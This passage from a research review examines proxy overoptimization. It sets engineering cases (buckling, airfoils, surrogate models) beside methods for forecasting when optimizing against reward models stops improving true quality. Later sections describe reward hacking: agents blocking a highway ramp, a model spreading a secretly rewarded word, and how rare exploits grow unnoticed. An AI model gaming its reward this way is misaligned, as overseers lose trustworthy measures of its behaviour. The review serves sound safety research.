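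Engineers took decades to agree on the cause. In 1942 Hsue-shen Tsien proposed that a shell jumps into a dented state as soon as that state has less energy than the undented one. If so, shells should fail at different pressures depending on whether the experimenter holds the pressure or the volume constant, but later tests found no difference. The accepted explanation comes from Warner Koiter's 1945 thesis, which attributed the weakness to small departures from the ideal shape. Experiments support it. According to *The most severe imperfection governs the buckling strength* (2024), eliminating severe defects from test spheres raised the ratio from about 0.05 to 0.86.

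### How a small flaw lowers the buckling load

Koiter's theory follows the load on a structure as a buckle grows. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, write it as

load / ideal load = 1 − Δ/ξ + αξ + βξ²,

where ξ is the size of the buckle and Δ the size of the flaw, both in scaled units. The coefficients α and β describe how the load on a perfect structure changes just after it buckles. If the load keeps rising, as it does for a simple straight column, a small flaw does little harm. If it falls, the flawed structure reaches a peak below the ideal load and then collapses.

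Setting the slope to zero gives the height of the peak. With α = 0 and β = −1, the load is highest at ξ = (Δ/2)^(1/3), where the loss is 3(Δ/2)^(2/3). With α = −1 and β = 0, the loss is 2√Δ.

| Size of flaw, Δ | Loss of strength if β = −1 | Loss of strength if α = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.01 | 8.8% | 20% |

The losses shrink more slowly than the flaws, so more careful manufacturing helps less than one might expect. In the last column, a flaw 100 times smaller still causes a tenth of the loss. Shells can be even more sensitive. Thompson and Sieber cite a calculation in which a flaw half as deep as the wall's thickness cut a sphere's buckling pressure to about a fifth of the ideal. In the aluminium shell, such a flaw would be a dent 1.25 mm deep.

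Most of these shells had not been optimized, so the tests show only that the formula overestimates strength. Optimization matters because it can change α and β.

### Why optimization brings failure modes together

Most structures can buckle in several ways, called modes. A flat panel with stiffening ribs can bow as a whole, or the skin between the ribs can wrinkle. Its ideal strength is the lower of the two loads at which these happen. Suppose the panel has a fixed amount of metal, with a share s in the ribs, and that it bows at a load of 200s and wrinkles at 200(1 − s). At s = 0.4, the loads are 80 and 120, so moving metal into the ribs raises the lower one. The ideal strength peaks at 100 when s = 0.5, where both modes occur at the same load.

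A stiffened panel is also most sensitive to flaws near that design. The slide *interaction of local and general buckling*, from a website about shell buckling, explains why. A real panel is never perfectly straight, so it starts to bend as soon as it carries any load. Bending adds compression to part of the skin, which wrinkles early and loses stiffness. The panel then bends more easily, which compresses the skin further. If the skin had much more strength than it needed, this would not start until much later.

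A mode that can buckle equally easily in either direction has α = 0, so on its own it follows the milder imperfection law. Thompson and Sieber represent the interaction of two modes, with sizes x and y, by a term in xy² in the structure's energy. When both modes become unstable at the same load, this term can make the load fall in direct proportion to the size of the buckle, as a negative α does. With coefficients of 1, a flaw of 0.01 then reduces the strength by 20% instead of 9%.

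This can make the optimized panel weaker than the other. If we assume for simplicity that the modes interact fully at s = 0.5 and not at all at s = 0.4, then with a flaw of 0.01, the optimized panel holds 80 and the other holds 73. With a flaw of 0.03, both hold about 65, and with a flaw of 0.05, the optimized panel holds 55 and the other holds 59. So whether optimizing for ideal strength goes too far depends on the size of the flaws.

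Ferrari and Sigmund (2018), in *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints*, found that the buckling modes came together in a computer-designed bracket. They made the bracket as stiff as possible with a fixed amount of material, while requiring a minimum ideal buckling load. Without that requirement, the second mode needed 2.7 times the load of the first. When the required load was 0.75 times a reference load, the two lowest modes practically coincided. At 1.25 times the reference load, the lowest eight were very close together, and at 2.0 times, all eight practically coincided.

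In their 2025 work, the same researchers simulated how such optimized structures fail. They designed a column from 1,504 possible bars, then added a sideways force of 0.1% of the main load to represent a flaw. The table's last column gives the ideal load multiplied by the ratio they reported.

| What the optimizer had to satisfy | Flexibility | Ideal load | Actual / ideal load | Actual load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
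| No buckling requirement | 31.5 | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| Ideal load of at least 6.9 | 32.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 6.2 |
| Ideal load of at least 13.9 | 33.4 | 13.9 | 0.88 | 12.2 |
| Limits on α and β as well | 37.9 | 25.6 | 1.08 | 27.5 |

Demanding a higher ideal load widened the gap between the proxy and the true objective, but this was not overoptimization, because the actual load still rose from 1.2 to 12.2. The gap is dangerous mainly to someone who trusts the proxy, because the third column would collapse suddenly at its foot before reaching its ideal load. With stiffer joints, the ratio fell only to 0.98.

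The last row shows the corrected design, for which Ferrari and Sigmund required α to be almost zero and β to be positive so that the load would not drop after buckling. This column held more than its ideal load but was 20.5% more flexible than the column with no buckling requirement.

These results fit the third explanation. Tolerance of flaws is like the second good in the two-good example, because the ideal load doesn't count it and the optimizer can trade it away. Random error in the proxy plays no part, since the formula gives the same answer every time.

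### Wings optimized for one flight condition

A wing has to work over a range of speeds and loads. Drag at one condition is a reasonable proxy for drag over the range, because an ordinary wing with low drag at one condition usually has low drag at nearby ones too. Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, showed how an optimizer can produce a design with low drag at the chosen condition but not at nearby ones.

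Drela had designed the wing section of Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft, by traditional methods. In the new study, a program reshaped it to minimize the calculated drag at a single lift coefficient of 1.25. (The lift coefficient measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed.) With 40 adjustable features, the drag at that point fell by 16%. (The paper's text gives 13%, but its drag figures imply 16%.)

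The saving came from a small bump. Air flowing over this wing separates from the surface and rejoins it further back, leaving a pocket of slow air, called a separation bubble, that causes drag. The bump filled the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump and formed an even bigger bubble. At higher lift, the flow became turbulent ahead of the bump, friction rose and the wing soon stalled.

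As Drela gave the program more adjustable features, the drag at 1.25 kept falling, but the range over which the wing improved shrank almost to nothing. Drela judged that the wing became considerably worse in practice. This is overoptimization of a proxy calculated from physics, with the number of adjustable features as the optimization pressure.

The usual remedy is to include more conditions in the objective. With two lift coefficients, 1.0 and 1.5, the program made two bumps, and the wing was still worse in practice than the original. With six, from 0.8 to 1.6, it made six bumps. The drag between the sampled points was much closer to the drag at those points, and the wing seemed slightly better than the original over the lower part of its range. Drela concluded that the number of conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of adjustable features, because a program with finer control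 of the shape can exploit smaller details of the flow.

A wing section for faster aircraft behaved similarly. Optimizing it at Mach 0.74 (74% of the speed of sound) removed a shock wave and cut the drag by 37%, but the drag at lower speeds rose considerably. Optimizing it at four speeds, from Mach 0.68 to 0.76, gave a good improvement over the original, though small bumps remained. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* reports that optimizing at one speed while limiting the drag at a second prevented the increase in drag at lower speeds.

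Drela blamed the objective, not the optimizer or the physics. The bump would still have scored well in a more accurate simulation, because the objective gave no weight to the flight conditions where the bump did harm. The case therefore also supports the third explanation, since different flight conditions favor different shapes and a wing can have only one. It also partly resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because drag at one flight condition predicts drag at nearby conditions only for ordinary, smooth wings. However, all the comparisons of optimized wings are calculations, not wind tunnel tests.

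### A learned stand-in for a slow simulation

Physical simulations are often too slow for a large search, so engineers train a fast model, called a surrogate, to imitate them. A surrogate is a learned proxy, like a reward model, but engineers can check it by running the simulation on any design the search proposes.

Dubourg, Bourinet and Sudret (2012), in *Reliability-based design optimization of imperfect shells using adaptive kriging meta-models*, used such a model to design a section of a submarine's hull. They wanted the chance of collapse at a depth of 250 metres to be below about one in a billion. One simulation took ten minutes, so running a billion to see a single failure would have taken 19,000 years.

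Their surrogate, a statistical method called kriging, gives a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty. For each design, they calculated an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the chance of failure. If the two differed too much, they ran new simulations near the uncertain boundary between survival and collapse, then refitted the surrogate. The optimizer changed the design only when the estimates were close. The search needed fewer than 850 runs, or about six days of computing. Further simulations confirmed that the surrogate had placed the boundary accurately.

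This is the same idea as retraining a reward model on the latest policy's answers, with a simulation in place of human raters. It protects against errors in the surrogate but not in the simulation. Dubourg and colleagues modelled only the two shapes of imperfection that were most dangerous for the initial design. A different design may be more sensitive to other shapes, and they note that a finer study would consider more shapes and update them as the design changed.

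A surrogate trained on a fixed set of past results is closer to an ordinary reward model. De and colleagues trained several models on 80% of the 582 shell tests to predict the ratio of actual to ideal load. A random forest, one of the better models, had a typical error of 0.059 on the remaining tests, compared with a standard deviation of 0.21 in the ratios. The uncertainty estimates varied much more in quality. Ranges meant to contain 95% of results contained 97.8% for a neural network, 82.7% for the random forest and only 38.4% for support vector regression.

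These figures describe shells like those people have already built and tested. If an optimizer searched for the shape with the highest predicted ratio, it would favour shapes whose ratio the model overestimates, and engineers would need new tests to measure the error.

### Setting limits in advance

The oldest protection is a margin. Engineers multiply the ideal load by a knockdown factor, which guidelines from NASA and the European standard Eurocode 3 base on the weakest test results. This is safe but wasteful. A single factor that covered all 582 shells would be 0.10, although the average shell held more than five times that. (The NASA guidelines reduce the waste by varying the factor with the shell's shape.)

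A margin based on ordinary designs may also be too small for optimized ones. In Ferrari and Sigmund's simulations, multiplying the ideal load by 0.9 would have given a safe estimate, with ample margin, for the column with no buckling requirement. It would have slightly overestimated the strength of both columns optimized for ideal load, which held 0.896 and 0.882 of that load.

Reliability-based design replaces the fixed margin with a limit on the probability of failure. Dubourg and colleagues compared it with a traditional worst-case method, which assumed the largest permitted imperfections and required the hull to survive at 340 metres. The probabilities in the table follow from the safety scores they report.

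| | Worst-case design | Reliability-based design |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of hull, relative to the water it displaces | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Chance of collapse at 250 metres | 3 in 10 million | below 1 in a billion |
| Chance of collapse at 340 metres | 8% | 5 in a million |

The hull designed by the worst-case method had an 8% chance of collapsing at the depth it was designed to survive, even though the method looked cautious. But all these probabilities depend on assumed distributions. The researchers had no data on the variation in the steel, so they used values recommended in a published code, and they chose the spread of the imperfections by rule of thumb. A chance of one in a billion depends on the far tails of those distributions, which are the hardest part to check.

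They also repeated the designs using quicker formulas from engineering codes, formulas that ignore the sideways collapse of the ring that stiffens the hull. In the worst-case design, the optimizer made the ring's main wall 25 times as tall as it was thick, compared with less than 10 times under the full simulation. The ratio stopped at 25 because of a separate safety rule, which worked because engineers already knew what the formulas left out.

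Another approach is to optimize for consistency as well as strength. *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties* (Liu, Xiao and Cirak, 2025) describes the design of a dome of metal struts with random flaws in its shape. A design that also minimized variation in the buckling load had 49% of the standard deviation of the design with the highest average load, but only 65% of its average. If safety means the load three standard deviations below the average, the more consistent dome is safer only if the stronger dome's standard deviation exceeds about 23% of its average.

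All these methods require engineers to know what the proxy omits and how to calculate its effect. *Probabilistic buckling of imperfect hemispherical shells containing a distribution of defects* (2022) notes that simulations can accurately predict the loss of strength when the shape of a flaw is known in detail. Even when engineers know how to calculate an effect, the optimization may not include it. *A review critique of optimal fail safe structural design* finds that optimization tools often neglect non-linear and dynamic effects that design guidelines recommend analysing.

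Developers can measure a reward model's known biases, such as a preference for length, but they have no equivalent of Koiter's theory to predict how much harm a given flaw will do after optimization. They also lack a complete list of the flaws. Drela's experience suggests that such a list is hard to write even when the physics is well understood. Drela expected that, with no limits on its shape, the Daedalus wing would become too thin to build. But on the faster wing, requiring a minimum thickness at one point left the rest too thin, and replacing that requirement with a limit on bending strain produced a deep hollow in the underside. Drela writes that neither problem was apparent at the outset.

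## Can the turning point be forecast from ordinary inputs?

Developers would like to predict the turning point before they start optimizing, using only outputs from the reference policy. The simplest candidate predictor is the proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set. More elaborate methods estimate the start of the curve, the effect of changing the proxy, the location of the peak, or the size of errors too rare to appear in a sample.

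### Accuracy on a test set

Developers usually compare reward models by how often they pick the better of two answers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its own test questions strongly predicted best-of-n results. Reinforcement learning results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

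Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a case in which more accurate AI judges usually trained worse policies. They compared judges that write out their reasoning before choosing between two stories with judges that give only their choice. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, which it did correctly for 79% of new pairs. The researchers used its choices to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then used those judges to train policies through online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices.

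At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on the test pairs more often than the answer-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model during training. In five of the eight, the uncertainty interval for this advantage lay entirely above zero. The policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their peak rating by the end of training, 130 points on average compared with 60.

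The same thing happened among versions of a single reasoning judge. The version saved after 250 training steps, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, which was 82.3% accurate.

The experiment does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse at training policies, because the judges also differed in how they were trained. The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, and the answer-only judges learned by imitating correct answers. The gold model was also an answer-only judge from the same model family, so it may have shared some of the answer-only judges' preferences. When a different model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show a clear preference. In one setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories opened with the same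 line.

Accuracy is a poor guide partly because it counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which mistakes affect training. An error on an answer that scores below the policy's starting average usually does no harm, because training moves away from such answers anyway. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, since a policy that often writes mediocre answers can otherwise get stuck on them. Accuracy measures that accounted for these differences usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of image-based rewards for robots, describes a reward model whose average results hid poor performance on the cases that optimization made more common.

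### The start of the curve

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a method called PACE, which forecasts how much human ratings will improve under light optimization. It requires a set of answers that several people have rated. The forecast is

gain in human rating ≈ A√d + Bd,

where d is the KL divergence itself, not its square root as in Gao and colleagues' formulas.

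Let J be an answer's human rating minus the average rating, and let Z be its proxy score in standard deviations from the average score. Then

A = √2 × average of JZ

B = average of JZ² − ⅔ × (average of JZ) × (average of Z³).

A measures how strongly ratings rise with the proxy score. The first part of B is negative if answers with extreme scores, high or low, tend to be worse than average. The second part corrects for a lopsided distribution of scores.

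The formula assumes that optimization multiplies each answer's probability by e^(tZ) and then rescales, as the optimal policy under a KL penalty does. When t is small, the average rating rises by about t times the average of JZ, and the KL divergence d is about t²/2. The gain is therefore proportional to √(2d) at first, and B adds the next term.

Five equally likely answers are enough to show the calculation.

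| Answer | Proxy score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |

The average rating is 3.4, and the proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2. JZ averages 1.13, so A is 1.6. JZ² averages −0.6 and Z³ averages zero, so B is −0.6. At 0.10 nats, the formula predicts a gain of 0.446, while the exact gain from reweighting the five answers is 0.439. The A term alone would give 0.506.

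The formula does much worse at locating the turning point. It peaks at √d = −A/(2B), or 1.78 nats, but a policy that chooses among five equally likely answers can't move further than log 5, or 1.61 nats. The exact gain peaks at 0.74 nats and then falls as answer 5 takes probability from answer 4. All the ratings were known here, so the error comes entirely from approximating the whole curve with two terms. Choi and colleagues interpret a negative B only as a sign that the gain is slowing, and they make no forecast beyond the range they checked, which ends at 0.10 nats.

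They estimated A and B on 30% of the items in each data set and tested the forecast on the rest. In three of the tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores as the true objective. In the fourth, the proxy was GPT-4o. The table below shows the results at 0.10 nats, and the units differ between rows.

| Items and proxy | Average gain | Average error using A alone | Average error using A and B |
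|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations, one human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories, one human rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

These errors are small, but the test items came from the same pools as those used for the estimates, and the gains come from reweighting existing items instead of training a policy. Fitting a flexible curve to ratings and proxy scores worked about as well.

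The forecast was much weaker for a policy that Choi and colleagues actually trained. They trained it with DPO and used a second reward model as the true objective. At an average of 0.04 nats, the true gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved. The forecast's average error was 0.017, only slightly lower than the 0.021 from predicting no gain.

A range of 0.10 nats is also very short. If proxy scores are normally distributed, it corresponds to raising the average score by 0.45 standard deviations. Best-of-2, the weakest best-of-n search, already uses log 2 − ½, or 0.19 nats. Of the 2,101 combinations of proxy and n that the researchers examined, only four fell within the range, all with n = 2 and a proxy that gave most items the same top score. In the earlier illustration of Gao and colleagues' formulas, best-of-n reached its turning point at 6.25 nats, more than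 60 times as far.

Developers who rely on such a limit also need to measure the divergence over whole answers. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% accuracy on 84 test cases between steps 15 and 45, while its logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. If that figure covered whole answers, a standard inequality would mean the chance of a correct answer could change by at most about 8 percentage points. The log may instead have averaged the divergence over individual tokens, which would give a much smaller figure. Chance and the way the model generated its test answers could also have contributed to the discrepancy.

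### The effect of changing the reward model

Developers often want to know what a policy will do if they replace or edit its reward model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, forecast this by sampling answers from the current policy and scoring them with both the old and the new reward model. For any feature of the answers, such as length, the forecast is

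change in the feature ≈ κ × covariance between the feature and the change in score.

The formula uses the covariance among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Early in training, κ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. If the answers whose scores rise most are also the longest, the formula predicts longer answers, even if the developer was trying to reward something else.

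To test this, the researchers made eight edited versions of a reward model, raising or lowering how much it rewarded headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth version, the placebo, left these rewards unchanged. The researchers recorded their forecasts, then trained six policies against each of the nine versions, for 54 runs of 200 steps each.

The forecast explained 82% of the variation in how headers, lists and length changed relative to the placebo. This figure depends on values of κ fitted to the same runs, and it covers only six of the eight edits. The researchers excluded the other two under a rule fixed in advance, because many answers grew until they hit the length limit. Developers would most want to predict failures of this kind. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the original reward model with three better ones and kept the values of κ from the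 first experiment. The forecast then explained 66% of the change.

A simpler forecast, based on how much each feature added to the reward model's score, explained only 50% in the first experiment. It explained 7% of the change in length, while the covariance explained 84%. When an edit increased the score for headers, longer answers that contained headers also scored higher, but length was not on the list of edited features.

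The same formula can forecast the gap between proxy and gold scores if the developer has gold scores for the sampled answers. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted and actual rankings of the six edits had a correlation of 0.94, with only two neighbouring edits in the wrong order. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, and the edits that had looked best early on were mostly among the worst. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the actual ranking at step 25 had also reversed by step 200.

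The three better reward models kept their predicted order up to step 200. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because three items have only six possible orders. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from edits that lower the value of something the policy already produces in large amounts. None of the three replacements did this for headers. After such an edit, the policy moved further than predicted, and the covariance changed along the way. In a follow-up experiment, the policy again moved further after a cut than after an equal increase, but this time the gold score did not fall with the distance, so the cause of the reversal is still uncertain.

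The formula also predicted the gap better than it predicted quality. When the researchers tested it on 13 earlier reward changes with known results, its ranking correlated with the change in the gap at 0.91 to 0.99, but with the change in the gold score at only 0.28 to 0.51.

### Finding the peak from paired scores

HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the turning point itself, using a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores. If r(u) is the true value at percentile u of the proxy's ranking, the average true value under best-of-n is the integral of r(u) × n·u^(n−1). HedgeTune finds the n at which this average stops changing, which is where

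∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0.

Suppose r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. The true value then follows the proxy closely up to about the 95th percentile and drops to zero at the very top. The equation puts the turning point at n = 10, where the average true value is 0.82. The average is 0.49 at both n = 1 and n = 100, and 0.09 at n = 1,000.

The method assumes the curve has only one turning point. If it has several, the solution could be a minor peak or a low point. Developers can avoid this by using the same data to calculate the average for every n and choosing the n with the highest average.

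Forecasts of the turning point still need enough gold scores at the top of the ranking. With the proxy that is right 99.9% of the time, a sample of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no bad outputs, and HedgeTune would then find no turning point. In the main test with trained proxies, a larger reward model had scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in all. The test therefore shows that HedgeTune can find the peak of a well-measured curve, but it doesn't show that a small sample is enough.

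HedgeTune applies directly only to best-of-n and similar methods. Khalaf and colleagues also suggest a way to imitate reinforcement learning without training, by setting n before each search to 1 plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If the proxy scores are spread evenly, the resulting policy is within 0.007 nats of the optimal policy with the same average score. A developer could use this to look for the optimal policy's turning point, but real training may not follow the same path. The DPO policy in Choi and colleagues' experiment achieved only half the gain of ideal reweighting, and in Wang and colleagues' runs, the response to an edit levelled off at about half the theoretical optimum.

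### Extrapolating to rarer cases

Hydrologists estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records by assuming that the largest values follow a regular pattern. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this idea, known as extreme value theory, to harmful answers. For each prompt in a test set, they measured the probability p that a model's answer would show a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then used the highest values of p to predict the maximum in a much larger set of prompts.

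The researchers convert each p to −log(−log p) and plot it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that are at least as risky. If the extremes are regular, the points for the riskiest prompts lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and a straight line on this plot means it keeps shrinking by that factor with each tenfold step. The predicted p is then at least 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460, for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts, and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

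In tests that used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the prompts were too low 72% of the time, because the curve mostly reflected typical prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets up to a thousand times larger than the sample. They assume that the new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones, and they warn that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to chance. Such estimates generally use few points because only a small part of a sample is relevant to the extremes (*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, 2026). Measuring each p can also take many samples, though Angell, Singhal and colleagues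 describe a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026).

Developers could try the same method on a reward model's largest errors, using gold scores to measure them. The method would suit best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, which changes the distribution of outputs at every step. It would fail if the worst errors had a different cause from the ordinary ones. The 99.9% proxy makes no errors on good outputs, so a sample of good outputs would contain no errors to extrapolate from.

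### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | Range tested | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set accuracy | Pairs of answers with known preferences | None specified | The errors that matter are rare in the test set |
| PACE | Answers that several people have rated | Up to 0.10 nats | Stronger optimization, or a few extreme proxy scores |
| Covariance forecast | Answers from the current policy, scored by both reward models | 200 steps for features, about 30 for the proxy–gold gap | The policy moves far enough to change the covariance |
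| HedgeTune | Answers with both proxy and gold scores | Best-of-n within a large scored sample | Too few gold scores at the top, or several turning points |
| Extreme-value forecast | Measured risks for hundreds of ordinary cases | Up to 1,000 times the sample size | Inputs change, or the rarest cases have a different cause |

Only HedgeTune returns a turning point, and it needs the most information about the true objective. The other methods can help researchers choose between two reward models or show whether light optimization is likely to help. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves can extend a measured rise and fall, but only after some optimization. The KL limit that Aouad and colleagues recommend depends on the amount of data, not on the flaws of a particular proxy.

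### Errors that are missing from the sample

All these forecasts can miss a rare, severe error, and a larger sample of ordinary outputs only partly fixes this. Suppose proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution and the true value is 0.8 times the score, except that one output in a million scores 10 and has a true value of −10. A sample of 1,000 outputs will almost certainly contain none of these exceptions, so PACE would estimate A as about 1.13 and B as about zero.

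The table compares that forecast with the exact result when optimization multiplies each output's probability by e^(t × score).

| KL divergence (nats) | Share of bad outputs | Forecast true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.52 | 0.8% | 0.81 | 0.67 (the peak) |
| 1.6 | 9% | 1.44 | 0 |
| 6.8 | 50% | 2.94 | −4.4 |

At 0.10 nats, the forecast is almost perfect. The turning point comes at about 0.5 nats, and by 1.6 the whole gain is gone.

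Knowing the exact averages over all possible outputs would hardly help. The bad outputs contribute −10 × 10 × 10⁻⁶, or −0.0001, to the average of JZ, and −0.001 to the average of JZ². Even with the exact averages, the two-term formula would put the turning point at more than 100,000 nats. The averages multiply a bad output's weight by its score (10) or its score squared (100), whereas optimization multiplies it by e^(10t), which is about 22,000 at t = 1 and 490 million at t = 2. Two proxies can therefore have nearly identical averages but very different turning points.

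When extreme scores do appear in the sample, they can distort the estimate of B. After Choi and colleagues added a large positive error to 1% of the proxy scores for stories, their estimates of B no longer had any useful relation to the original ones.

Shang and colleagues proved that if a proxy is wrong only on outputs that are improbable at the start, training on it stays close to training on the true objective for a limited period. They assume a simplified policy that follows the exact gradient of the average score. The guaranteed period grows only with the logarithm of the errors' rarity, so each thousandfold reduction in their initial probability extends it by the same amount. For example, if the period is one unit for errors with a probability of one in a thousand, and each reduction adds 1.5 units, the period for errors with a probability of one in a billion is only four units. A higher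 starting rate of reward hacking also doesn't always mean that it takes over sooner. *SimHack* (2026) found that, from the same starting policy, reward hacking can take over at very different times under different training settings.

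## Does divergence come gradually or suddenly? Reinforcement learning

In reward model experiments, the gold reward usually levels off slowly and stays near its peak for a while before falling, so a developer who measures it regularly can anticipate the decline. Training against a reward with a loophole can change a model's behavior much more suddenly. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect gave a small language model a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word was almost absent at first, then spread to half of the answers in about 20 training steps.

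Averaging probably explains part of the contrast. A reward model has many flaws, and a policy may start to exploit them at different times on different prompts, so the average changes smoothly even if each change is quick. If a reward has one large loophole instead, exploiting it produces one large change.

### Abrupt changes between weaker and stronger agents

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt published influential early evidence of sudden divergence. They trained agents in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues later reused, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They tested nine flawed proxies across these four environments and varied the agents' capability by changing neural network size, training length, the precision of the agents' actions and the noise in their observations.

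More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped sharply at some level of capability as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the traffic simulator, for example, agents with small neural networks let cars merge onto the highway, while agents with larger ones blocked the ramp.

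Small differences in capability can have this effect when an agent picks whichever strategy scores higher. Suppose that merging normally earns a proxy score of 10, and that blocking the ramp earns 9 with clumsy control and 11 with precise control. As control improves, the best available proxy score never jumps, but once blocking scores more than 10, the agent switches from merging to blocking and the true reward drops suddenly. Researchers see this abruptness when they compare separately trained agents, which doesn't show how quickly behaviour changes within a single training run.

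Such a drop is hard to predict by extrapolating from weaker agents, so Pan and colleagues proposed detecting it by comparing an agent's choices with a trusted policy's. Their detectors worked well in some settings, but each did little better than guessing in at least one.

### A simple growth model

Within a single run, steady growth can look like a sudden change. Suppose a share p of the policy's outputs use an exploit, and each training step multiplies the odds of the exploit, p/(1 − p), by a constant factor e^s. This happens if every step multiplies each output's probability by e^(h × score) and rescales, and exploiting outputs always score higher than the rest by the same amount. After t steps,

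odds = e^(st) × p/(1 − p).

The exploit reaches half of all outputs when the odds equal 1, which takes

t = ln((1 − p)/p) / s steps.

That is 4.6/s steps from a starting share of 1% and 9.2/s steps from 0.01%, so an exploit that starts a hundred times rarer takes only twice as long. The table shows an exploit that starts at 0.01%.

| Time (units of 1/s steps) | Share of outputs using the exploit |
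|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 4.6 | 1% |
| 6.9 | 9% |
| 9.2 | 50% |
| 11.5 | 91% |
| 13.8 | 99% |

The exploit stays below 1% of outputs for the first half of the time it takes to reach 50%, so a developer who reads a few dozen outputs during that period will probably miss it. Later, it rises from 9% to 91% in 4.6 units of time. If outputs that use the exploit are worthless, the average true value falls in proportion to their share, so it barely changes for a long time and then drops sharply, even though the odds of the exploit grow by the same factor at every step. The date when hacking starts also depends on the chosen threshold, since the exploit reaches 2% of outputs 3.9 units before it reaches 50%.

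The model's weak point is its constant factor, because training can reinforce an exploit only when the policy produces it. With 128 outputs per step, an exploit with a share of 0.01% turns up about once in 78 steps. For a policy with just two behaviours, the basic policy-gradient method raises the log of the exploit's odds by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the exploit's share. That amount is tiny when p is small, so reaching half from 0.01% takes about 93 times as long as from 1%, compared with about twice as long if the factor were constant.

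### Words that start out rare

Prime Intellect's experiments allow a rough test. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for a different word in each run. The last column gives the growth model's prediction at 4.4 steps per unit, the rate that fits the two most common words.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach half | Predicted steps |
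|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 28 |

The constant factor works for the common words but greatly overestimates the speed of the rare ones. The policy-gradient rule underestimates it. The rule predicts that "Tuesday" should take about nine times as long as "midnight" to reach half, but "Tuesday" was already close to half by step 100, which is more than five times as long as "midnight" took.

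The starting shares of the rare words are uncertain. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of stories out of 640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared in only one. One appearance in 640 is consistent with a true share as low as 0.004%, but even then the growth model predicts only about 45 steps. Besides differing in frequency, the words differed in how easily they fit into a forest story. "Copper" fits easily, but the model had to write a different kind of story to include "Tuesday".

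Measuring the starting share of a very rare exploit by plain sampling takes a huge number of outputs. The non-profit EleutherAI is testing a shortcut for models that reason before they answer. It inserts the first few words of a line of reasoning that leads to the exploit, measures how often the model then uses the exploit, and corrects for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself.

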